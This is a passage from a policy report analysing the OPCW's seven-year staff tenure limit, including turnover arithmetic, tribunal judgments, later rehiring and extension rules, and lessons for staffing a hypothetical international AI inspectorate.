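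The second reason is to prevent bureaucracy. Abe writes that tenure limits are meant to stop organisations from growing too large and becoming set in their ways. A limit does little about size, since the OPCW refills each post when its holder leaves. It may help with habits, because someone who arrived from a chemical plant last year is more likely to question an old checklist. However, support staff and linguists can stay for decades, and newcomers have to learn the procedures from somebody, so the people with the most influence over office routine may be those exempt from the limit. A limit also creates office work. The workload of the OPCW's personnel department doubled in 2003, when enforcement began.

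Regular vacancies let an organisation hire people with recent experience, such as engineers who know the equipment industry uses now rather than seven years ago. Tenure limits help in this way only if qualified people are available to hire, and the OPCW had already run short of munitions specialists in 1997. When specialists are scarce, forcing an experienced one out can leave the post empty or filled by someone weaker. For this reason, Abe doubts that one limit suits every job. Finance and administration are much the same in any international organisation, but inspection is highly specialised, and Abe would leave room for a different rule there.

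Although nationality is not among the three reasons, it has surely mattered, because each departure opens a post that another country's citizen could fill. In the OPCW's *Amendment of the OPCW Tenure Policy to Allow Rehiring on an Exceptional Basis* (2025), the Executive Council allowed the organisation to rehire a few former staff and asked for yearly reports on how the change affected recruitment from a wide range of countries.

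The argument about managers who cannot say no seems the strongest of these, and it applies to any organisation. The argument about fresh expertise is stronger in fields that change quickly and have many practitioners.

### What a limit does to turnover

The disadvantages of a tenure limit can be quantified. Suppose an organisation has a constant number of posts and fills each vacancy immediately. A fixed share *h* of its staff resigns each year, regardless of length of service, and anyone still there after *T* years must leave.

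If the organisation hires *R* people a year, then *R*e^(−*ha*) of those hired *a* years ago are still in post, as long as *a* is less than *T*. Adding up everyone hired over the last *T* years gives the total staff, which is *R*(1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*. Yearly turnover is the number of people hired in a year divided by the total staff:

turnover = *h* / (1 − e^(−*hT*))

With a limit of seven years and an illustrative resignation rate of 8 per cent a year, *hT* is 0.56 and e^(−0.56) is 0.571, so 57 per cent of recruits stay until the limit. Turnover is 0.08 divided by 0.429, or 18.7 per cent a year. Resignations account for 8 percentage points of this and the limit for the other 10.7.

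By the same reasoning, the share of staff with less than two years in post is (1 − e^(−2*h*)) / (1 − e^(−*hT*)), or 34 per cent. Without a limit, turnover would equal the resignation rate, and only 15 per cent of staff would have less than two years in post, while 57 per cent would have served for more than seven years.

According to Abe, the OPCW's limit covers about 350 Professional staff. The table applies the formula to an organisation of that size.

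| Limit | Resignations per year | Turnover per year | Staff under two years in post | Vacancies per year in 350 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8.0% | 15% | 28 |
| Nine years | 8% | 15.6% | 29% | 55 |
| Seven years | 8% | 18.7% | 34% | 65 |
| Seven years | 0% | 14.3% | 29% | 50 |

The nine-year limit that the Director-General proposed in 1999 would have required about ten fewer recruitments a year than the seven-year limit. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the extra turnover comes from having such a limit at all.

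The 14.3 per cent in the last row is one-seventh, the turnover rate that member states would set as their target in 2003. A seven-year limit produces that rate only if nobody leaves early. If 8 per cent of staff resign each year, the limit has to be about ten years to keep turnover down to one-seventh.

A limit adds less turnover where people leave quickly anyway. With a resignation rate of 25 per cent, a seven-year limit raises turnover to about 30 per cent, because few people stay long enough to reach it. If an AI inspectorate kept losing its engineers to companies, its main problem would be those resignations, and the limit would add little to it.

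The formula probably understates the effect of a limit, since it assumes that people resign at the same rate with or without one. Someone who must leave in year seven has good reason to start looking for work in year five and to accept the first suitable offer. A successor who is still learning the job then often fills the post during the seventh year.

### When the founders reach the limit together

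The formula applies to an organisation that has been hiring steadily for many years, not to a new one. If a new organisation hires 100 people on the same day, and 8 staff resign and are replaced each year, 57 of the original 100 will still be there seven years later, and all of them will have to leave at once. With steady hiring, the limit would remove about 11 people a year.

The wave then repeats, because the organisation has to hire 57 successors at the same time, and 33 of those will reach their own limit together in year 14. Another 19 people will do so in year 21. Resignations flatten the wave, so the problem is worse for an organisation that people like working for. If nobody resigned, all 100 posts would fall vacant together every seven years.

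The hypothetical AI body with 120 posts would hire 54 people in the six months before its treaty took effect. With the same resignation rate and a seven-year limit, about 31 of them would have to leave within six months, and the body would lose a quarter of its experience.

The OPCW had hired its inspectors this way, in two large training groups a year apart. The start date of the seven-year limit therefore determined when the OPCW would lose most of its founding inspectors. Some governments wanted to count from the organisation's opening in 1997, but the Director-General resisted because so many inspectors would then leave at once. The Conference left the question to the Executive Council, which failed to agree in September 1999 and again in May 2000. Governments then lost interest for two and a half years.

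In December 2002 a new Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter, said that until the Council decided the matter, he would treat seven years as the norm but renew some contracts beyond it. According to the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2003), a quarterly on chemical and biological weapons, he told the Council in March 2003 that tenure was a "thorny but unavoidable issue". By then the first inspectors had served nearly six years.

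The Council could count the seven-year limit from the OPCW's opening in 1997, the adoption of the regulations on 2 July 1999, or March 2003. In *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the US ambassador, Eric Javits (2003), argued that counting from 1997 would disrupt the secretariat's work, sharply raise member states' contributions and lead many staff to file complaints. He argued that counting from 2003 would only postpone the crisis. He preferred July 1999, partly because it would be easiest to defend in court, as a regulation normally applies from the day it is adopted. On 28 March, the Council chose the July 1999 date.

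This gave the OPCW more time, but it also started the seven-year count on the same day for everybody in post on 2 July 1999. An inspector who had arrived in May 1997 and one who had arrived in June 1999 would both reach the limit on 2 July 2006. Without further measures, the OPCW would have lost two years' worth of recruits on that day.

Governments therefore added a plan to spread out the departures. The Conference interrupted its first review of the Convention to hold a special session on 30 April 2003, where it adopted *Tenure Policy of the OPCW* (2003). Turnover among staff subject to the limit was to average one-seventh a year from 2003. The Director-General could keep some people for longer than seven years, but this authority would expire on 1 January 2009. On that date, no more than 10 per cent of the non-exempt staff who had been in post in July 1999 could remain. Everyone over the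 limit had to leave by 31 December 2009.

If all the departures came from the founding group, a rate of one-seventh a year over the seven calendar years from 2003 to 2009 would replace the whole group by the final deadline. After six years, 14 per cent of the group would remain, slightly above the 10 per cent cap, but some founders had already left before 2003. The Council also asked the Director-General for criteria to decide who should leave, including the principle of "first in, first out".

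A plan like this can only work if some staff leave early and others stay late. By Abe's figures, around 40 to 50 staff a year were being replaced, or 11 to 14 per cent of the 350. Some of them still had years left under the seven-year limit, counted from 1999.

In December 2006 the Conference extended the Director-General's authority to keep staff past the seven-year limit until 29 April 2012 and dropped the 10 per cent cap. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) describes this as a "one-time measure" that sets no precedent. Russia had asked for the same deadline to finish destroying its chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2003), and the OPCW needed inspectors to watch that work until it was done.

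In November 2011 the Conference extended the authority again, to 29 April 2016, and again called it a one-time measure. But the OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy of the OPCW* (2011) was much narrower. The Director-General could now make exceptions only for the verification and inspection of destruction, nobody who received one could serve more than ten years in total, and the Council would get a yearly report on the posts concerned. On a plain reading, the ten-year limit excluded the entire founding group, because ten years from July 1999 had ended in July 2009.

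An inspector who joined in May 1997 and benefited from every exception could have stayed until April 2012, almost fifteen years, despite the seven-year limit. The limit still had a large effect on everyone who did not get an exception. The repeated extensions suggest that governments adopted it without working out who would monitor the destruction of the weapons, although they knew in 1999 that destruction would take many years.

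### Staff who went to court

The people who left early had less reason to accept the plan, and some sued. International organisations are generally immune from national courts, so their employees take such disputes to special tribunals. OPCW and CTBTO employees use the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva.

In the leading case, Judgment 2407, six OPCW employees, five of them hired as inspectors, challenged the loss of their jobs. All six had joined in 1997 or 1998, and most of their contracts ended in June 2003. In mid-May 2003, about two weeks after the Conference adopted the turnover target, the acting head of human resources told five of the six that the OPCW would not extend their contracts. The sixth was told in June. They had worked there for between five and six years, but only about four of those years counted toward the seven-year limit because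 it was measured from 1999.

The six argued that the OPCW had added a new condition to their employment shortly before their contracts ended and had not explained why it had chosen them. They asked for their jobs back or two years' pay. In February 2005 the Tribunal rejected all their claims. It reasoned that the seven-year limit had been part of their contracts since they were last renewed, in 2000 or 2001. Putting the limit into practice required some policy on who would leave when, and the Tribunal thought any such policy would be hard on somebody. It also reasoned that, because a fixed-term contract carries no right to renewal, the turnover target had not deprived them of anything they were entitled to, and that the target was a sufficient reason for letting a contract lapse.

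Abe finds it hard to accept that turnover alone is reason enough to end someone's service. If it is, the Director-General can let go anyone whose contract is about to expire without saying why that person was chosen over another. Abe thinks the OPCW should also have to give an individual reason, such as performance. He criticises, too, the Tribunal's view that backdating the start of the seven-year period was not retroactive. Until governments fixed a starting date, nothing had limited how many times a contract could be renewed, so staff arguably lost something when a limit was introduced.

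A second judgment from the same day shows that the Director-General's freedom had limits. The head of the OPCW's budget and finance branch had joined in August 2000 on a three-year contract. She had long been in conflict with her superior, the Director of Administration, over financial calculations. In April 2003, by her account, he told her he would "make her life miserable". On 13 May he recommended against renewing her contract, citing her performance and changes in the post. Six days later the human resources department told her the reason was the turnover requirement.

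The Tribunal did not believe the OPCW's explanation. According to the summary of Judgment 2408 in the United Nations' *Juridical Yearbook* (2005), the Director of Administration's recommendation did not mention turnover, and the OPCW had followed no procedure for choosing who should leave under the policy. The judges concluded that the OPCW had used the policy as a pretext for ending a personal conflict. They set the decision aside and awarded her almost nine months' salary, €25,000 in moral damages and €3,000 in costs.

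Together, the judgments partly support Abe's worry. An employee can win with evidence of another motive, and she had a good deal of it, including a written recommendation that contradicted the official explanation. Someone whose superior was more careful in writing would have had a much weaker case. A later challenge to the tenure policy also failed (Judgment 2660), according to a table of cases in the *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* by FICSA, a federation of international civil servants' associations.

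A CTBTO employee won a similar case in 2004. The CTBTO had put its seven-year limit into an internal directive but had not mentioned it in the employee's contract. The Tribunal held in Judgment 2315 that such a limit binds staff only if it is part of their contract, and it overturned the decision not to renew. The OPCW's six inspectors and officials lost partly because their renewed contracts were based on regulations that contained the limit.

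An interim AI body could avoid most of this litigation with little effort. If it wants a tenure limit, it should state the number of years and the date they run from in every letter of appointment, beginning with the first. It should also publish the criteria for early departures before it needs them, and have someone other than the employee's direct superior apply them.

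## What the limit cost the OPCW and how it was loosened

In 2023, 35 OPCW inspectors reached the end of their permitted service, and 21 of them were team leaders, according to the organisation's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). These departures are better evidence of what the organisation lost than the court cases of 2005, which were about what employees lost when they had to leave.

Thirty-five departures is a large number for one year. With steady hiring and no resignations, a seven-year limit would produce that many each year only in an inspectorate of 245 people. The OPCW's first two training courses together provided for about 215, and inspectors have had less to do since member states finished destroying their declared stockpiles.

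The departures probably resulted from earlier ones. The Director-General's power to keep inspectors past the limit expired in April 2016, and people hired that year to replace them would have reached the limit in 2023. If the OPCW replaced the 35 promptly, another large group will probably leave around 2030.

The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) records that in November 2022 member states noted that 21 team leaders would leave the following year and projected a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. It attributes the shortage partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the OPCW carried out few inspections and too few new inspectors gained the experience they needed for promotion.

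The tenure limit and the pandemic made each other's effects worse. The pandemic left fewer juniors ready to take over from the 21 team leaders, many of whom could have stayed until the juniors caught up if there had been no limit. An inspector who joined in January 2020 spent three of her seven years with few inspections to go on. In a permanent post she could have made up the time later, but at the OPCW she had only four years left.

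### What the performance figures show

A shortage of experienced inspectors ought to show up somewhere in the OPCW's results. The OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025) compares three years of results with their targets, and several of the measures bear on verification:

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry inspections finalised within ten days (target 98%) | 85% | 96% | 100% |
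| Industry declarations evaluated within 30 days (target 99.5%) | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Chemical weapons inspections finalised within ten days | 48 | 52 | 29 |
| Designated verification staff prepared for non-routine missions (target 100%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The organisation does not appear to have been in trouble, since industry inspections became more punctual in the year the 35 inspectors reached their limit and again the year after. The OPCW attributes the 2024 result to a new internal system that tracked deadlines weekly so managers could step in when one was close.

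However, most of these figures measure punctuality. Suppose a new team leader walks past a storage tank that is missing from the plant's declaration, and a more experienced one would have asked about it. Her report can still be complete, well written and on time, so the inspection would count as successful in the figures. Nobody would learn of the mistake unless a later team found the tank.

The OPCW's inspection workload also fell while experienced staff were leaving. Chemical weapons inspections dropped by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and in late 2024 member states still expected industry inspections to return to their normal level in stages. The loss of 21 team leaders might have caused delays if the workload had been full.

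Work other than inspections also showed signs of strain. In mid-2024 the OPCW paused the modernisation of its verification analytics system because of "staffing constraints", and the project reached 60 per cent completion instead of the planned 90. The same constraints, together with other priorities, delayed a new industry module for its verification database, which reached 40 per cent instead of 60. These delays are weak evidence against the tenure limit, because the module had already been stuck at 10 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, and "staffing constraints" could mean slow recruitment, illness or a lack of money, among other things.

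The OPCW also counts what it does to preserve knowledge of chemical disarmament. In each of the three years it produced five knowledge products, a category that includes lessons learned and databases on destruction technologies, and it held two workshops in 2024. These numbers measure effort and do not show whether new inspectors use the databases.

### The secretariat's own account

The secretariat says that the seven-year limit does harm. Its fullest recent statement is in the OPCW's yearly *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). According to the note, the limit makes it difficult to keep the right balance of technical specialities among inspectors, and also affects their training, the OPCW's help to member states, knowledge transfer and succession planning.

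These claims are plausible and come from people well placed to know, but they include no figures, and the same note reports that the secretariat maintained its readiness throughout the year. Eleven new inspectors completed initial training, and 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use, so nobody knows how well the OPCW would carry one out. Its closest experience comes from missions it set up case by case in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

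The note is much more specific about other obstacles to a fast response, which would delay experienced and inexperienced inspectors alike. By the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated the airports or other points where inspectors may enter. For 107 states, the OPCW had no record of the radio frequencies its teams could use. Only three-quarters of member states had issued or promised the two-year visas that the Convention requires, or did not require visas for inspectors travelling on UN papers.

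The secretariat also has an interest in the answer, because its Professional staff would benefit personally from a looser limit and any Director-General would like more freedom to choose whom to keep. That is a good reason for governments to ask for numbers, though it does not make the claims false. The Director-General reports to them every year on how the limit is working. The Executive Council considered and noted the report for 2024 in July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025). Governments' decisions based on these reports cite them at length but repeat few of their figures, apart from the number of departures in 2023.

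An AI inspectorate could get better evidence by collecting it from the start. It could record each team's years of inspection experience and the number of discrepancies the team found. It could also occasionally send a second team to the same data centre without showing them the first team's report. If experienced teams kept finding things that new teams missed, member states could measure what they lose when an experienced inspector leaves.

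### The return to Syria

Syria shows why the loss might matter even when routine inspections go well. It joined the Convention in 2013, and inspectors spent the following years trying to establish whether it had declared its whole chemical weapons programme. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW had its best chance yet to find out. In *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Director-General called the situation a "historic opportunity" and warned that the work would need substantially more resources.

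An inspector who joined the OPCW in December 2013, during the first months of work in Syria, would have reached the seven-year limit in December 2020. By 2025, nobody from that period could still hold a post covered by the ordinary limit unless the OPCW had rehired them. Their reports and photographs remain in the files, but an inspector who interviewed a Syrian official in 2014 might notice that the official's account had changed. A successor would notice only if the old notes recorded the relevant detail and the successor knew where to look.

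The secretariat set up an Office of Special Missions in 2025 to run this work and similar operations elsewhere. In the readiness note, it said the office would need staff with the highest level of skill and knowledge, and it welcomed its new power to rehire former staff. It is hard to tell how much the veterans of 2013 would help, but an investigation that restarts after a decade is about the worst case for an organisation whose staff leave after seven years.

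### Rehiring former inspectors

Governments first loosened the limit for inspectors. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (December 2014) allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors for up to three years, after at least one full year away. Rehired inspectors could make up no more than 20 per cent of all inspectors at any time. The Director-General could rehire someone only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available. Governments also said the measure set no precedent for most other categories of staff.

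The OPCW reviewed the power to rehire former inspectors repeatedly and kept it each time, with small changes. In October 2017 the Executive Council recommended replacing the full year away from the organisation with a "break in service" of no stated length, which appears in all the later decisions. The recommendation, set out in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2017), also ruled out rehiring the same person twice and required the Director-General to consider promoting a serving inspector before rehiring a former one. Without that requirement, a returning team leader could take the post that a junior inspector had spent six years working towards.

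In 2017 the Council gave a stronger reason for rehiring inspectors than governments had given three years earlier. It called the power to rehire a critical requirement for continuity in the inspectorate and pointed out that similar organisations could keep some staff for longer. The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) then gave returning inspectors the additional duty of passing on their knowledge through mentoring, cross-training and contributions to technical databases.

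The next review was due in 2021, but governments did not renew the power until November 2022, when they already expected the shortage of team leaders. They renewed it again in November 2024 and slightly changed the ceiling, from 20 per cent of serving inspectors to 20 per cent of authorised inspector posts, so that it no longer falls when posts are vacant. In an illustrative inspectorate with 100 posts and 80 serving inspectors, the old rule would allow 16 rehired inspectors and the new one allows 20.

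The OPCW can rehire former inspectors only if nobody else qualified is available. If the Director-General applies this condition strictly, a steady number of rehires would suggest that the limit regularly removes people whom the OPCW cannot replace, either by recruiting someone new or by promoting a serving inspector. This evidence would be weaker if managers defined "relevant experience" so narrowly that only a former inspector could have it.

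In its 2025 readiness note, the secretariat says that rehiring has had a "noticeable positive impact" on the OPCW's work, mainly because the returning inspectors share their knowledge, but it again gives no measurements. The behaviour of member states is somewhat better evidence. They have called the power to rehire exceptional since 2014, and interim in the later decisions, but they have kept renewing it. Many of them want to keep the tenure limit and have little reason to do the secretariat a favour, so the renewals suggest that they saw a real need for rehiring.

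### Why general rehiring failed in 2023

The seven-year limit applies to laboratory chemists, declarations analysts, lawyers and managers as well as inspectors. Between 2020 and 2022, the ambassadors of Uruguay and Australia led talks on two modest changes for all of these staff. The Director-General would be able to extend a few contracts beyond seven years and rehire some former staff after a substantial break.

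In September 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama, Susannah Gordon and Elizabeth Ward Neiman, tried again, holding five meetings in under two months. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the vast majority of delegations supported changing the limit as long as the changes were modest and clear. Delegations agreed fairly easily on extensions, but some would not accept rehiring. They feared it might further disadvantage regions that already had too few people on the staff, and they pointed out that the OPCW could rehire inspectors anyway.

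Their fear is well founded. Former staff come from the countries the OPCW recruited from in the past, so a region that had few staff then has few people who could return now. A newcomer from that region who competes for a post with a former analyst can hardly match her seven years of experience at the OPCW, so selection on merit tends to reproduce the old distribution of nationalities.

Suppose, for illustration, that a region supplied 10 per cent of former staff but now supplies 20 per cent of new recruits. If the OPCW fills 20 posts with former staff, in proportion to each region's share of them, the region gets two posts instead of the four it would get through new recruitment. The difference is a tiny share of the secretariat, but a tenth of the region's staff if it has only 20 people there.

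Extensions also keep a post from newcomers, but for at most three more years, after which anyone can apply. Candidates from under-represented regions do not have to compete against a former insider, because there is no competition until the post falls vacant. This may explain why delegations that opposed rehiring could accept extensions, although the co-facilitators do not record this argument.

Gordon and Ward Neiman circulated a compromise, but a last meeting on 14 November ended without agreement on rehiring. They removed the rehiring provision from the draft, and the Conference adopted the rest on 30 November. Under the decision, which the OPCW (2023) published as an amendment to its tenure policy, the Director-General may extend a contract beyond seven years for up to three more years, one year at a time. No more than ten posts may have such an extension at once. Extensions are allowed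 only if the organisation needs continuity in a particular function or project and the person's evaluations show excellent conduct, performance and sharing of knowledge.

The decision came too late for most of the team leaders who reached their limit that year. Even if it had been in force in January, ten posts would have covered fewer than half of them.

Extensions bring back part of the problem that the limit was meant to solve, because staff and governments can lobby for them. Some staff can now hope for an eighth year, then a ninth, then a tenth. An analyst in that position might hesitate to press an awkward question about an influential member state. The ten-year ceiling keeps this risk small, and a single three-year extension would have reduced it further because staff would need the organisation's approval only once.

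### What had changed by 2025

In November 2024, a year after general rehiring failed, New Zealand and Mexico circulated a new proposal for it to the Conference. The Conference agreed to let the Executive Council decide, and the Council adopted the proposal on 6 March 2025. The OPCW decision includes no explanation of why opposition had faded, but several of its provisions address the objection raised in 2023.

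The Conference responded most directly to states worried about their share of posts with the Action Plan on Geographical Representation, a separate commitment to recruit more widely that it adopted on the same day as the extensions. Under the 2025 decision, the Director-General must consider geography when designating posts for which former staff may apply. Former staff must compete with everyone else for these posts. They may return only once under this decision, and rehired staff may hold no more than 20 posts at any time.

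Former staff must normally wait at least three years before being rehired. This gives newcomers a chance to hold the post in the meantime and makes it harder for a manager to treat rehiring as a delayed extension. But the Director-General may waive the break if urgent needs require more qualified candidates, and frequent waivers would remove much of that protection.

The departures of 2023 and the new work in Syria probably helped the proposal too. But governments had known about the coming shortage since 2022 and still did not agree to rehiring in 2023. The Action Plan and the precise limits on rehiring seem more likely to have changed minds, because they addressed the reason delegations had given for refusing.

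The OPCW now has three ways around the seven-year limit, apart from the standing exemptions for support staff and linguists:

| | Rehiring inspectors | Extending contracts | General rehiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2014, last renewed in 2024 | November 2023 | March 2025 |
| Who is eligible | Former inspectors | Staff reaching the limit | Former staff, for designated posts |
| Break required | Yes, of any length | None | Normally three years |
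| Extra service | Up to three years | Up to three years, one at a time | Up to seven years |
| Ceiling | 20% of inspector posts | 10 posts | 20 posts |
| Condition | No other qualified candidate | Need for continuity, excellent record | Open competition |

General rehiring is the most generous of the three, since it doubles a person's possible service to 14 years. Someone rehired this way cannot then have an extension, but neither decision seems to rule out the reverse order, in which a staff member serves ten years with extensions, leaves for three and returns for seven, for 17 years of service in total. Few people are likely to want this, but it shows how exceptions can add up when governments adopt them separately.

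### How much difference thirty posts make

The ceilings for extensions and general rehiring total 30 posts, which would be about 9 per cent of the roughly 350 Professional staff the seven-year limit covered in the 2000s. The share is a little higher today because the OPCW has slightly fewer staff.

At the illustrative resignation rate of 8 per cent used earlier, the limit removes about 37 of the 350 each year. If every extension lasted the full three years, ten posts would allow three or four extensions a year. If every rehired person stayed seven years, 20 posts would allow about three rehires a year. Together, the two powers could keep or bring back about one in six of the people the limit removes.

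Even if the OPCW used both powers fully, only about 9 per cent of staff would have more than seven years' service, against 57 per cent without a limit. The separate power to rehire inspectors would raise the 9 per cent somewhat. If the OPCW had, for example, 100 inspector posts, it could fill 20 of them with rehired inspectors, bringing the number of staff with more than seven years' service to 50, or 14 per cent.

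The OPCW therefore remains an organisation in which most people are fairly new. Yet exceptions for 30 well-chosen posts could do a lot of good, because some staff have knowledge that is hard to replace. The only analyst who has followed a difficult country's declarations for seven years is much harder to replace than a procurement officer, whose successor can learn most of the job from the rules. A secretariat may have only a few dozen people like that analyst, so managers could avoid much of the damage by using the exceptions for their posts, with little effect on turnover. Managers could also waste the exceptions on popular colleagues or nationals of influential states, so the yearly reports on why each extension was necessary are useful.

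Timing also limits what the exceptions can do. The team leaders who left in 2023 completed the normal three-year break only in 2026. By then, some will have settled in other countries and jobs and may not want to be rehired, and their knowledge of current equipment and procedures will be out of date.

### The reviews of 2026 and 2027

All three exceptions come up for review at about the same time. The power to rehire inspectors was due for review at the Conference session of 23 to 27 November 2026. The decision on extensions set a first period of three years, which ended on 30 November 2026, three days after that session closed. The Council is to evaluate how the limit works with the extensions and then advise the Conference whether to continue, change or end them. On that timetable, the Conference might not decide until late 2027. The Council must also evaluate general rehiring in 2027.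 It would make sense to consider the two together, since both affect how many posts open up for newcomers.

As of early December 2026, no decision from these reviews is publicly known. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* mentioned the 2027 budget, elections to the Executive Council and a report on the Convention's implementation among the business of the November session. It did not mention tenure, though a short news report might well leave out a staffing review. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue still under construction, lists two decisions from the Council's October session, one on the 2027 budget and the other on an agreement with Ireland.

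A delayed review need not end the power to rehire inspectors, because the 2024 decision has no expiry date. It is less clear whether a delay would end the other two powers. The decisions that granted them both mention possible "non-renewal", which suggests that governments expected to have to renew the powers, but neither decision gives an expiry date. This uncertainty would matter to any staff member whose extension runs into 2027.

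The reviews coincide with a shortage of money. Sabrina Dallafior, who became Director-General in July 2026, told the Conference that member states had failed to pay about 20 million euros that year, roughly a quarter of the budget. She had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December while they reviewed their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). If the pause lasts and inspections stop, the inspectors who joined after the 2023 departures will miss out on field experience, as the 2020 recruits did during the pandemic, while their seven-year limits continue to run.

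## Choosing service limits and keeping knowledge in an AI body

Governments gave the OPCW a strict limit and then loosened it three times between 2014 and 2025. The founders of an AI inspectorate could copy several other models. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)'s *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) quotes many of them. IRENA does not carry out inspections, but like the OPCW it has a seven-year limit, which its member states have argued about for years. The table also includes two other organisations outside arms control, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the contract agents whom EU institutions hire for auxiliary tasks.

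| Organisation | Normal limit | Ways to stay longer or return | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | 7 years | Exception to keep essential expertise or memory; rehiring after more than a year away | Executive Secretary, advised by a panel |
| IAEA | 5 years, exceptionally 7 | Long-term contracts, renewable until retirement; rehiring after more than a year away | Director General, advised by a panel |
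| IRENA | 7 years | One extension of up to 2 years; rehiring after 30 months | Director-General; open competition for rehiring |
| OECD, grade A5 and below | 5 years | Open-ended contract after five satisfactory years; rarely, up to 3 more years | Secretary-General, advised by directors |
| OSCE | 10 years, with at most 7 in one post | None | – |
| EU contract agents, auxiliary tasks | 6 years in one institution | A different institution or type of contract | The new employer |

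### What the other limits have done

The CTBTO's exception usefully requires a panel to compare the person in the post with other candidates before the Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, decides. A manager therefore cannot simply assert that nobody else could do the work. Exceptions seem to have been rare. JIU (2012), a review of the IAEA by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, describes CTBTO staff as having to leave "without exception".

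The CTBTO set its seven-year limit in an internal directive. The fixed-term contract provisions in its *Staff Regulations and Rules for the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023) cap each contract at three years but set no limit on total service. A directive is presumably easier to change than the OPCW's regulation, which only the Conference can amend. The seven-year limit was still in force in February 2026, when the CTBTO (2026) readvertised the job of head of human resources and stressed the need for succession planning.

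Most Professional staff at the IAEA get a three-year contract and perhaps a two-year extension. Some then receive a "long-term" contract for five years, which the agency can renew until they retire. A proposal for a long-term contract has to address whether the post needs continuity, whether the person's work and conduct are excellent, and whether their skills will stay useful for the whole of their expected service. According to JIU, the Director General approved 20 to 25 of these contracts after each of the panel's two meetings a year. Successive Directors General kept the share of long-term staff to an unwritten limit of 40 per cent.

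In late 2011, 54 per cent of the 419 Professional staff in the Department of Safeguards had long-term contracts, compared with 18 per cent in the four departments that work on nuclear energy, applications, safety and technical cooperation. Both groups worked under the same rules and the same Director General. This is good evidence that managers of inspection work want people to stay, although it does not show that those who stayed inspected better.

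In 2011, less than 3.6 per cent of the IAEA's Professional staff left through rotation, fewer than the 5.1 per cent who retired. In the two years to June 2025, 249 people left, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). That is about 11 per cent a year, below the one-seventh (about 14 per cent) that governments set as the OPCW's target. Of the 1,136 regular Professional staff who remained, 277 will reach retirement age within seven years and 83 are on their final contract.

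Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, thought even this system drove specialists away. He proposed giving new staff a choice between the existing contracts and an open-ended one, which the agency could end at any time with notice (Goldschmidt, 2010). Engineers from industry would find such a contract familiar. However, an inspector whom the Director General can dismiss at any time is easier to pressure than one with three years guaranteed. An AI inspectorate that offered open-ended contracts should list the permitted grounds for dismissal and let staff appeal.

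In *Professional staff*, the IAEA defends rotation partly on the grounds that member states benefit when their nationals come home with new expertise. Former AI inspectors could help their own countries' regulators in the same way, which would matter most to countries with few AI specialists.

IRENA's member states first tried a temporary exception. The *Decision on temporary measure on length of service of staff* (2017) allowed everyone then serving up to four extra years, and noted that the young agency needed more empirical evidence about tenure. With the ordinary extension, the longest possible service became 13 years. The exception delayed departures but did not spread them out. By 2021 the Director-General expected Professional staff to start reaching their limits in 2024, with a peak between 2026 and 2030.

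The Director-General then proposed open-ended contracts for some Professional staff after five years, much like the OECD's, and no limit for support staff. Governments accepted the change for support staff in IRENA's *Length of Service for Staff in the General Service Category* (2022), but kept the seven-year limit for Professional staff. The only exception is in IRENA's *Decision on the Break in Service for Re-employment of Former Staff Members* (2025), which lets them return after 30 months away and serve up to 13 years in total, but not in their old post or a similar one. That restriction protects newcomers, but it also stops the agency from recovering lost knowledge, which is the whole purpose of the OPCW's rehiring of inspectors.

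The evidence on whether service limits save money is mixed. IRENA estimated that its 2021 proposal would save $4.2 million over ten years on Professional staff, about 2 per cent of their cost, mainly because fewer people would move to and from their posts. It would have added $2.3 million for support staff. By contrast, JIU reported that the IAEA's secretariat had calculated that rotation saved money. Whether limits save money probably depends on how steeply pay rises with seniority and how much each relocation costs.

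The EU's limit comes from its Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, the rules for its non-permanent staff. A contract agent who has served six years in one institution can apply to another, so the EU keeps some of what she knows. An AI inspectorate would have no sister institutions, so a cap without exceptions would send its staff back to governments and companies.

### Knowledge that ages and knowledge that lasts

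Knowledge of a particular AI model can go out of date quickly. When a company releases a successor, an evaluator who has learned the old model's weaknesses has to find out which remain and whether there are new ones.

A tenure limit is a slow way to keep staff knowledge current, although the pace of change in AI seems to favour rotation. With a seven-year limit and 8 per cent of staff resigning each year, the average person in post joined just over three years ago. Nobody could evaluate today's models with only what they knew then. A two-year limit would cut the average time in post to about one year, but the body would have to replace 54 per cent of its staff annually. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). A course of that length would take up a quarter of a two-year term.

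Evaluators and workload analysts therefore have to keep learning in post by testing new models as they appear. Testing can't teach them everything, because companies don't publish how they organise a large training run or where an engineer might hide one. Someone who left a company last year knows these things, so a steady supply of recruits with recent company experience is valuable, mainly in the 30 or so posts of the illustrative 120-post body that deal directly with models and workloads.

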